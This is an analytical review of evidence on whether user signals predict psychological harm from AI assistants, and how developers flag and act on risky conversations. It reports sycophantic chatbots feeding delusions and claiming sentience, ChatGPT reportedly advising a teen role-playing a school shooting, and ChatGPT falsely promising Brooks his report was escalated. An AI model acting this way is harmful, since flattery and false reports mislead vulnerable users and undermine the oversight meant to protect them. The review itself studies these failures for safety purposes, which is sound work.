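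number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show the dependency profile (roughly 25% against 21%). The number was also 23 for emotional topics compared with policy. For people who had both a warm version and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, it was 11 (about 27% against 18%).

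The first estimate is uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase, and a conventional 95% interval would run from almost no difference to about 9 points. The estimate for the combination is more certain, and the combination is closer to how people use AI companions.

"Harm" is a strong word for what these numbers measure. Warm versions lowered the average liking slope, which alone would move some people's slopes from just above zero to just below it. The numbers may therefore reflect many tiny shifts around zero rather than one person in every 11 or 23 developing a real problem. The wellbeing questionnaires found no average difference between warm and cold versions, which favors the milder interpretation.

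### Do people keep using it?

Checking whether people keep using an AI after the payments stop tests whether they want to use it more directly than a question about sadness does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Four weeks after this period ended, 14 of 65 people (22%) in the chatbot group said they had continued, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group.

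The analysis included only people who completed the trial, and not all of them answered the follow-up, so dropout could have distorted the result. If every missing person from the chatbot group was still using Replika and no missing person from the word-game group was still playing, the two rates would be equal, at 43% of everyone who originally joined each group. Under any less extreme assumption, the word-game group would have the higher rate.

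This result is a good reason to doubt that reported sadness at stopping, or a stated intention to seek companionship, leads to heavy use among people who didn't choose a companion in the first place. It is still compatible with the finding that warm AI leaves people sad to stop. Word games are a demanding comparison because they are designed to bring people back every day, and people may miss something without going back to it. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support than word-game players after one week and after two, but the difference was gone by the end of the third.

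People may follow an assistant's advice more without liking the assistant more. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) tested three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to be more active. One was instructed not to show empathy, one behaved as the model normally would, and one followed a method based on how health professionals respond to patients. Each participant used each version for a week, then went through all three again.

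Participants often rated the version without empathy slightly higher, for example 4.06 out of 5 for usefulness compared with 3.87 for the most empathetic one. But their intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the empathetic version, by about 0.011 points a day, or nearly half a point over six weeks. Many participants hadn't noticed that the versions differed in empathy.

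If this result holds up, a developer who chose between coaches by their average rating would pick the less effective one. But the evidence is weak. The researchers analysed only 13 of the 33 people who started. The ratings did not differ significantly, and the two faster trends were barely significant among many comparisons. Participants reported their own step counts, which rose over the study whichever version they were using.

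Dropout may have skewed the ratings. Of the 18 people who did not finish, nine had last talked to the version without empathy, six to the standard version and three to the most empathetic. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that empathy keeps people engaged. If they are right, the people who most disliked the unempathetic coach weren't there to rate it. But these numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in five.

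*Bloom* (2025) describes a similar separation in a four-week trial of an activity coach. Usability ratings fell over the trial, both for people whose app included a language model and for a control group. Participants' satisfaction with their own physical activity rose in both groups, by 1.4 points with the language model and 1.0 without. Usability ratings may have fallen because the novelty wore off or because real faults irritated people. Either way, participants became more satisfied with their activity while rating the tool lower, so a drop in usability ratings is not in itself a warning sign.

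### Trends that point upwards

Ratings can rise over repeated sessions. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a version with access to their earlier conversations, some a version with access to their answers to a long questionnaire, and some a version with no information about them. In all three groups, people came to see the AI as more useful over the sessions, and repeated exposure explained the change better than personalisation did.

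The trial counted only people who completed every session, so the rise in the average could not have come from a change in who was rating. Those who dropped out might have become less impressed if they had continued. The trial also lasted only five days. People may need a few sessions to learn what an assistant can do, and boredom could still set in after a month.

Different measures of use can also move in opposite directions. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an 18-day field experiment in which some users of an AI platform interacted with a more personable, relationship-oriented character. The character increased the total time people spent by 9.3% in the first six days, 6.4% in the next six, and 2.6% in the last six. Its effect on the number of sessions grew, though the evidence for that growth is weak. People seem to have come back more often for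 shorter visits. A developer would therefore conclude that the character was becoming more attractive or that its novelty was wearing off, depending on whether they measured visits or hours.

### Collecting a trajectory

Outside a trial, developers rarely have enough ratings from one user to see a trend. A user who rates 0.6% of turns, as the programmers who used Cider Chat did, would take more than 3,000 turns to give 20 ratings. A trend in those 20 might also reflect only a change in when the user chooses to rate.

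A developer can do better by choosing a random panel of new users and asking them the same few questions at fixed times, say after one week, one month and three months. The times should be fixed because heavy users reach their twentieth session long before occasional ones. The questions should cover both how much people like the assistant and how hard they would find it to stop using it, since a question about satisfaction alone would miss Karl's pattern. The developer should keep asking people who have stopped using the assistant, and should randomly assign some panel members to an unchanged version whenever it releases an update. Otherwise, the developer couldn't tell whether a fall in ratings after three months came from habituation, higher standards or the update.

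## Which signals predict harm

A panel like this would show whose ratings fall and who finds the assistant hard to give up, but not whether either pattern is a sign of harm. Saying that a signal "predicts harm" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of study.

In the weakest sense, a signal predicts harm if harmed people show it more often than unharmed people. One survey can test this if it includes both groups. For example, if lonely users have longer sessions than other users, session length is correlated with loneliness.

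To predict harm, a signal has to appear before the harm and help identify who will later experience it. To test this, researchers record the signal, wait, and then measure the outcome in everyone, including people who have stopped using the assistant. They also need to know how people were doing at the start, because otherwise they may find only that, for example, people who were already lonely stayed lonely.

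The strongest claim is that whatever produces the signal also causes the harm, so changing it would prevent some of the harm. Showing this usually takes an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of the assistant. Karl had just moved to a new city, which may explain both his isolation and his long evenings with the assistant. If so, his long sessions could be a good reason to check on him, even if cutting them to 20 minutes would not reduce his isolation. A developer can use a forecast to decide whom to check on, but needs evidence about causes to decide what to change in the product.

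### Time spent with ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two papers that draw on the same randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in detail, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* combines it with data from ordinary users.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of these, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

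Among people who started the month equally lonely, those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended it lonelier. They also socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The coefficient for daily time was 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper's main text doesn't state the unit of time, so it is unclear how large these differences are. If the unit is one minute, someone who used ChatGPT for ten more minutes a day would score a full point higher on dependence. If it is the typical spread between users, someone whose use was higher by that amount would score only 0.10 points higher.

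Time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in how much people socialised, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change. Suppose a developer with 1,000 such users flagged the 100 who spent the most time. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 18 of those 100 would also be among the 100 whose socialising fell most, compared with 10 if the developer had picked at random. The real distribution of time was lopsided, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that time alone would miss most of the people whose socialising fell.

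Even this overstates how well time spent using ChatGPT predicts harm. The researchers totalled that time over the same month in which they measured changes in loneliness and socialising. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and then turned to ChatGPT. A forecast would have to use, say, time spent in the first week to predict changes over the following three. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that long use caused the loneliness. People who socialised less at the start later used it slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09.

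The trial also had few users like Karl. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The analysis loses some of the benefit of randomly assigning people to voice or text. People spent longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with text (4.4). When the researchers compared people who had spent the same amount of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent. But someone who types to ChatGPT for six minutes a day is unusually keen for the text group, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for that long is typical. If keener people tend to be more dependent whichever version they use, text will look worse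 in this comparison even if it has no effect.

In the same trial, dependence rose faster with daily use among people assigned impersonal topics, such as history or budgeting, than among people free to choose their topics. A developer who looked for dependence only in emotional conversations could miss these people. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it more dependent than those who hadn't. They reported this earlier use at the start, so it counts as a predictor, though it may only reflect what kind of person seeks out a companion. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent, but the researchers asked about trust at the end of the month, so dependence may have led to trust.

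Among about 400 ordinary users, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which OpenAI's classifiers detected affection or a search for support. This suggests that the classifiers reflect reasonably well how people see ChatGPT. But considering ChatGPT a friend isn't harm, and the researchers had no wellbeing questionnaires for these users.

The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for up to three months. Emotional cues stayed level or declined for most users and rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increases.

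### Forecasting wellbeing a year ahead

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, come closer to testing a forecast because they surveyed people twice, about a year apart. The first survey had 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them answered the second. The researchers measured engagement by how much the chatbot had become part of daily life (intensity), how much people used it for company, and how much they told it about themselves.

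Intensity was the only one of the three that predicted whether people would still use chatbots a year later. It nearly doubled the odds, apparently for each standard deviation of intensity. About 75% of the people who answered again were still users. For someone with that average chance, an extra standard deviation would raise it to about 86%. Intense users, including those who hadn't started out looking for a companion, also later sought more company from the chatbot and confided in it more.

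The results for wellbeing are much weaker. None of the three measures in the first survey had a significant direct link with wellbeing in the second, once the researchers adjusted for wellbeing in the first survey and engagement in the second. They did find small indirect links, because people who were more engaged in the first survey tended to be more engaged in the second, and people who were more engaged in the second reported lower wellbeing. These indirect links were −0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing for intensity and −0.02 each for company and self-disclosure.

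When the direct and indirect links are added together, intensity one standard deviation above average predicts wellbeing about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later. That difference is far too small to identify which individuals are likely to be harmed.

Even the indirect links may not mean that chatbot use affects wellbeing, because the second half of each relies on answers given in a single survey. A user who loses her job in month ten might feel worse, see fewer people and talk to the chatbot more. Her answers would fit the researchers' explanation even though the chatbot didn't cause her unhappiness. The same problem affects their finding that people who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and that this accounted for much of the link with lower wellbeing. They asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether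 it had fallen.

The survey also lost many of the users who would matter most, since each extra standard deviation of intensity lowered the odds of answering the second survey by about 37%. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a Heckman correction, which uses an estimate of how likely each person was to return to adjust the results. Like the weighting of survey answers, it can't account for reasons for leaving that weren't reflected in the first answers.

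Experiments give little support to the idea that a chatbot's manner alone lowers average wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was and found practically no difference in wellbeing after a month. These results don't establish the effects of a year's use, and averages can't rule out rare harm.

### The chat logs of people who were harmed

Researchers can study rare harm by starting with people who have suffered it. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. One had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

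The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A language model then checked each message against these definitions. On a sample of 560 checks, its answers matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was moderate overall (a kappa of 0.57) but varied widely across the kinds of message. Kappa was only 0.08 for messages in which the chatbot exaggerated its abilities, so that label is almost useless.

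Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and described users or their ideas as having grand significance in 37.5%. Over 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, or over 80% according to the paper's introduction.

The study doesn't establish that sycophancy is a strong warning sign of harm. Its logs show how common sycophancy is among harmed users, but a developer needs to know how common harm is among users who get sycophantic replies. The study can't be used to estimate this because it has no comparison group. Its participants had all reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion.

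Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of a million users come to harm, and that 90 of those 100 are "heavily flattered", meaning that most of the assistant's replies to them show signs of sycophancy. The risk for a heavily flattered user then depends only on how many unharmed users are also heavily flattered.

| Unharmed users who are heavily flattered | Number of them | Harmed and heavily flattered | Risk for a heavily flattered user |
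|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 899,910 | 90 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 45% | 449,955 | 90 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 9% | 89,991 | 90 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the top row, harmed and unharmed users receive flattery equally often, so flattery doesn't help predict harm. In the bottom row, it raises the risk of harm tenfold. The logs are equally consistent with all three rows.

Ordinary conversations may well score quite high too. Moore and colleagues count a message as sycophantic if it restates what the user said to show understanding, and 36.3% of the chatbots' messages did this. A message that begins "So your boiler has been off since Friday" would seem to qualify. The researchers say that their labels describe what happened to these users and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from others.

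To find out whether flattery is more common in harmed users' logs, a developer could apply the same labels to the logs of users who reported no harm but used the same model over the same months and for about as long. To estimate how likely harm is when flattery appears, the developer would also need to know how common the harm is overall.

The logs do allow comparisons between messages, though not between people. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message as after other messages.

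That last result may not show that romance keeps people talking, because the researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations. If relative position means the fraction of the conversation already past, a message halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. Romantic messages would therefore seem to prolong conversations even if they were only more common in long ones. A better test would take conversations that had all reached, say, message 50, and compare those that had included a romantic message by then with those that hadn't. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could result from heavy use as well as cause it.

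Two researchers read every message in the logs that a language model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). These rates come from users already known to have been harmed, and they would almost certainly be lower among ordinary users. Nobody checked all the unlabelled messages, so it is unknown how many suicidal or violent messages the model missed.

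Evidence that sycophancy can cause delusions comes mainly from theory. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and varies how sycophantic the chatbot is. More sycophancy leads this user into false beliefs, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the user being irrational. But a simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, who may also stop chatting or ask a friend.

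### Off-track alerts in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists have used repeated ratings to try to predict harm since at least 2001. Clients fill in a standard questionnaire before each session, and a computer compares their scores with those of earlier clients. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 60 studies of the practice.

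The comparison uses an expected recovery curve, so an alert depends on how far a client departs from the expected course rather than on the level of distress alone. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* explains that statisticians fit a typical starting point and rate of change to the records of past clients, then set a warning threshold that only the clients with the poorest progress cross. Suppose clients who began with a distress score of 80 averaged 70 by the fifth session, and only one in ten was still above 82. A new client who began at 80 and scores 84 at that session is off track, while someone who has come down from 100 to 84 may be doing well.

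The OQ-45, a widely used questionnaire, presents the comparison as a colour. According to *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration*, green means adequate progress, yellow means inadequate progress, and red means a risk of dropping out or ending up worse. White means the client is already in the normal range.

In one study that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists predicted that 3 of 550 patients would deteriorate. 40 patients did, so the therapists identified at most 3 of them. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* cites the same study as evidence that a routine questionnaire predicts deterioration better than therapists do. This should concern developers, because their reviewers also judge people from conversations, and know them much less well than therapists know their patients.

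Therapists predict deterioration poorly, however, so an alert can outperform them even if most of its warnings are false. In routine practice about 8% of patients get reliably worse, according to figures in *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*. Suppose an alert catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 64 who will get worse and 184 who won't, so about one alert in four is right. A therapist can tolerate that, since a false alarm leads only to a conversation about how treatment is going.

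An alert's accuracy is hard to measure when therapists act on it. If a therapist sees a red alert and changes the treatment, and the patient then recovers, the alert will count as a false alarm. Researchers therefore have to test alerts on patients whose therapists don't see them, such as the control group in a trial.

*Why do patients go off track?* found that suicidal thoughts, motivation, life events and the number of sessions so far predicted whether patients went off track, but the quality of their relationship with the therapist did not. That relationship is probably therapy's closest equivalent to liking an assistant, so the result fits the finding that thumbs ratings are poor at exposing harmful conversations.

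What people say may also help predict harm. The OQ-45 study scored the emotional tone of what patients and therapists said in sessions, and the average tone differed between the alert colours, more clearly for patients than for therapists. But a difference in averages doesn't show how many red-alert patients the tone would identify, and the colours are themselves only forecasts of how patients will do.

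Telling therapists how their patients are progressing helps a little. The largest analysis, of 58 studies, found an average benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, and 0.17 for patients who weren't improving as expected. With a benefit of 0.15, a randomly chosen patient whose therapist got feedback would do better than one whose therapist didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. Some smaller analyses had been more encouraging. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites an analysis of three studies that found an average effect of 0.39, and an analysis of five studies in which 12% of patients got worse with feedback and 20% without. A later analysis of 12 studies found an effect of 0.10, which had disappeared by follow-up.

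The largest analysis also found that the odds of dropping out were 1.19 times as high without feedback as with it. *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy* describes this as a 20% reduction in dropout, which overstates the effect. If 20% of patients would drop out without feedback, an odds ratio of 1.19 means that about 17% would drop out with it.

The help that comes with an alert seems to matter more than the alert itself. When therapists also got tools for working out what had gone wrong, such as extra questionnaires and instructions, the benefit for off-track patients was between 0.35 and 0.49. Some studies found no benefit from alerts alone, and suggest that alerts can demoralise therapists who don't know how to respond. In very severe cases, such as inpatients with personality disorders, feedback has had no effect and may occasionally have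 done harm.

Even these modest benefits may be inflated. In most trials, the questionnaire that produced the feedback also measured success, so patients who knew their therapist was tracking their scores may have answered more positively. The questionnaire can also miss what matters to patients. *Deterioration in mental health* found that, for patients, getting worse includes feeling overwhelmingly depleted and having trouble functioning in daily life, which symptom scores alone don't capture.

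### What would carry over to assistants

The most useful idea to borrow is comparing each user's changes with an expected course. A developer could add wellbeing questions to its panel and work out how people who start at a given level usually change. Karl's two-hour sessions might be normal for someone who has always used the assistant that way, but a rise from 20 minutes to two hours in five weeks, while his answers about sleep and friends got worse, would be much more unusual.

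Therapy also shows that the questions should be about the person's life. Clients report how they have been, not how much they liked the session. Such questions would help with Karl, but not with Owen, who felt fine.

The recovery curve itself wouldn't apply to AI assistants. People enter therapy with a problem that they and their therapist expect to improve, so a lack of progress is a warning. But Ruth came to learn bookkeeping, so there is no reason to expect her wellbeing to improve, and if it declines, the assistant probably isn't the cause. A developer would have to look for unusual decline in people whose wellbeing is expected to stay the same, and many of the declines it found would be due to divorce or bereavement.

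The rarity of harm is an even bigger obstacle. The hypothetical alert was right one time in four when harm affected 8% of patients. If harm affected one user in 1,000, the same alert would be right one time in 250. A developer would need either a much more specific signal or a response so mild that hundreds of false alarms would hardly matter.

Finally, an alert in therapy reaches a trained person who knows the client, will see them next week and can change the treatment. An assistant's developer usually has nobody in that position. Since alerts helped little even in therapy when they came without a plan for responding, a developer shouldn't expect much from detection alone. Unlike a therapist, though, a developer can randomly assign different versions of the assistant to thousands of consenting users and test whether the assistant contributes to the harm.

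### How the signals compare

The table sets out what each signal has been shown to predict. "Main confounder" means the most likely reason that the link could mislead.

| Signal | Outcome | Design | Strength | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with ChatGPT | Change in socialising over the same month | Trial in which people chose their own time (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*) | Correlation of −0.217 | Events that isolate people and leave them more time to chat |
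| Earlier use of companion chatbots | Emotional dependence a month later | Same trial, asked at the start (Fang and colleagues) | Coefficient of 0.12 | The kind of person who seeks a companion |
| Trust in the chatbot | Emotional dependence | Same trial, asked at the end | Coefficient of 0.13 | Dependence may produce trust |
| Intensity of companion use | Still using chatbots a year later | Two surveys (Zhang and colleagues) | Odds ratio of 1.95 | Intense users were less likely to answer again |
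| Intensity of companion use | Wellbeing a year later | Same surveys | About −0.06 standard deviations | Unhappiness during the year may increase use |
| Sycophantic replies | Delusions and other psychological harm | Logs of 19 harmed users (Moore and colleagues) | Unknown without a comparison group | Sycophancy may be as common in harmless chats |
| Romantic messages | Length of the rest of the conversation | Same logs | More than twice as long | Long conversations may simply contain more romance |
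| Thumbs up | A classifier's rating of potential distortion | Rated conversations with Claude | Slightly more common on flagged conversations | Both rose over the same months |
| Off-track alerts shown to therapists | Symptoms at the end of treatment | Combined trials (de Jong and colleagues) | Benefit of 0.17 standard deviations for off-track patients | The same questionnaire often supplies both alert and outcome |

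## From a flagged conversation to a decision

A classifier scores each conversation and flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. The developer also decides what happens after a flag, and the options differ greatly in what they can achieve and how much harm a mistake can do.

| Response | What it can achieve | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reply | Offers help within seconds, such as a hotline number | An irrelevant number, which users may learn to skip |
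| Human review | Catches some of the classifier's errors | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Brings in someone who can be there in person | Someone learns a secret, and may react badly |
| Ban | Stops the assistant from helping with a plan | A harmless user loses the service |
| Referral to the police | May prevent a death | Officers arrive at the door of someone who was no danger |

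A developer should want more certainty before taking a step that does more damage when it is wrong. If a correct action does an amount of good *B* and a mistaken one does an amount of harm *C*, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the flag is right is above

C ÷ (B + C)

If showing a hotline number needlessly does a thousandth as much harm as showing a needed one does good, the developer should show it whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.1%. If a mistaken notice to a parent does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold is about 9%. If the ratio for a police visit is a quarter, the threshold is 20%. These ratios are invented and people will disagree about them, but a developer who sets a threshold has in effect chosen a ratio.

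### How many flags are right

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a week and one in 1,000 is harmful. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful. Under the ratios above, that is more than enough to justify showing a hotline number but slightly too low to justify alerting a parent.

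Human review can raise the predictive value. If reviewers confirm 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 720 correct flags and about 500 false ones remain, which gives a predictive value of 59%. But the developer then acts on only 72% of the harmful conversations, because the reviewers dismissed some that the classifier caught.

Reviewing 10,890 flags at five minutes each would also take 23 people a 40-hour week. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need over 11,000 reviewers working eight hours every day. The developer can cut the work by raising the threshold, but will then miss more people in danger.

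Even a small shortage of staff causes long delays. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and reviewers can read 900, then after a month 3,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one waits more than three days if staff read them in order. In Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI says that full-time employees review all flagged content before it notifies a parent, and that it aims to do so within an hour. A developer with too few staff can meet such a target only by reading the highest-scoring conversations first. Staff may never reach the conversations at the bottom of the queue, which would include many by people who hint at trouble without stating it.

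### Adding up one person's flags

A developer can get much more out of a weak classifier by counting flags per user. Suppose the classifier catches only 30% of a harmed user's conversations and still wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The developer looks at each user's last 20 conversations and acts on three or more flags. If every conversation has the same chance *p* of a flag, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* flags is

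(number of ways to choose *k* conversations from 20) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ

For a harmed user, *p* is 0.3 and the chance of fewer than three flags is about 3.5%, so the rule catches about 96.5% of harmed users. For an unharmed user, *p* is 0.01 and the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1%. If one user in 1,000 is harmed, then among a million users the rule correctly identifies about 965 and wrongly identifies about 1,000. Its predictive value is therefore about 49%, six times what the much more sensitive classifier achieved on single conversations.

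This works only if the trouble shows in all 20 conversations. If it shows in five, the rule catches about 21% of harmed users, and if it shows in one, about 0.5%. Counting flags therefore works for someone like Karl, whose evenings with the assistant look worrying only when taken together, but it would almost always miss a user who mentions a suicide plan for the first time. A developer needs a separate rule for a single alarming message.

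The errors also have to be independent, and they often won't be. Someone writing a crime novel with an assistant will talk about murder in most sessions, and a classifier that mistakes one chapter for a threat will probably do the same with the next. Suppose one harmless user in 100 writes such fiction and the classifier flags half of those conversations. If it flags other harmless conversations about half as often as before, the overall false-positive rate is still 1%.

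| Per million users | Independent errors | One harmless user in 100 writes crime fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed users flagged | 965 | 965 |
| Harmless users flagged | About 1,000 | About 10,100 |
| Predictive value | 49% | 9% |

Pooling has lost nearly all its benefit, and a test on single conversations would not reveal the problem because the false-positive rate hasn't changed. Missed cases can cluster too. If the classifier catches 30% of harmful conversations because it detects every one from 30% of harmed users and none from the rest, checking 20 conversations per user will still identify only 30% of harmed users.

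The developer can reduce false alarms by treating all flags from one writing project as a single flag, or by having a reviewer mark the account as a novelist's. But a person can use fiction to rehearse a real plan, and a reviewer who has dismissed flags on 15 chapters may not look closely at the next one.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, and OpenAI banned the account (Mother Jones, 2026). On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: the user's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator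 (Q107, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*).

The classifier had found the account and people had read the conversations, so better detection would not have changed the outcome. The decision depended on the rule for referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time. She said the company had since made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. She added that the company would refer the same account today.

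She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. She did not say when the attacker opened it. A ban closes an account and may also stop the developer from seeing what the person does next, so it is a poor substitute for a referral when staff think someone might be dangerous.

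OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal. The company's investigators wanted to refer far more, but its legal team wanted more privacy for users. The company also pointed to the distress that police can cause a young person and their family by arriving unannounced.

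Staff also debated the case of a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photos of students he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT reportedly played along and suggested where to enter the building. OpenAI did not contact the police, and the employees know of no violence by him since.

Both decisions have to be judged on what staff knew at the time. The Tumbler Ridge killings and the fact that the Texas user hasn't attacked anyone don't by themselves show whether either decision was right. Based on what staff knew, the case for a referral looks stronger in Texas, because the pictures linked the fantasy to a real gun, a real building and real people.

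Judging the rule itself requires knowing how many users trigger similar flags and what they go on to do. Suppose 500 users a year trigger them, and one of those users would carry out an attack. If a police visit prevents an attack half the time, the police would make 1,000 visits for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that to save eight lives, particularly if most visits were a quiet conversation with the parents, though it would be harder to accept if officers arrived with guns drawn.

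Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

### Flags without a response

Less is known about what happened to the flags in two other cases. In May 2025, ChatGPT led Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This is good evidence that the company had the means to detect such a conversation, but weaker evidence that anyone ignored a warning, because running the tools afterwards can't establish whether OpenAI was running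 them on Brooks's chats at the time or whether a flag would have reached a reviewer.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report it through the chat. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler describes these as false promises. They could harm monitoring, because users who believe they have filed a report have no reason to look for another way to report the problem.

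Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Even if the court accepts the allegation about flags, their purpose will matter, because even an accurate score does not alert anyone who could help if the developer computes it only to compile statistics.

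### A test of alerts to parents

Outsiders can test whether a flag leads to action by pretending to be users in danger. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment, is the most detailed attempt so far. It reported that some alerts arrived late or not at all, which OpenAI disputed.

Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts registered as teenagers' and linked each one to a parent's account before the conversation began. They played four characters in crises involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. One was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, and another was a 16-year-old who had hidden a year of purging from her family. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. They were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

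Alerts did arrive on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers entered 990 prompts on one account. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The account produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers entered 450 prompts on another account, 251 of them serious. It also produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither alert from the second account showed the parent when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no more as the disclosures continued.

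Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. A rule like "three flags in 20 conversations" would have this effect. If a teenager had previously used ChatGPT only for homework, the rule would not trigger an alert at the first sign of a crisis.

OpenAI argued in a statement to Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that if the parental controls were not yet fully active, the tests "would not establish whether parental safety notifications work as designed". It told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and updated a help page to say so. Engadget reported that OpenAI also said a technical problem may have delayed messages.

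Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that, before testing, the institute confirmed with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched. This doesn't answer the objection, because a fully launched feature can still take three hours to start working on a newly linked account.

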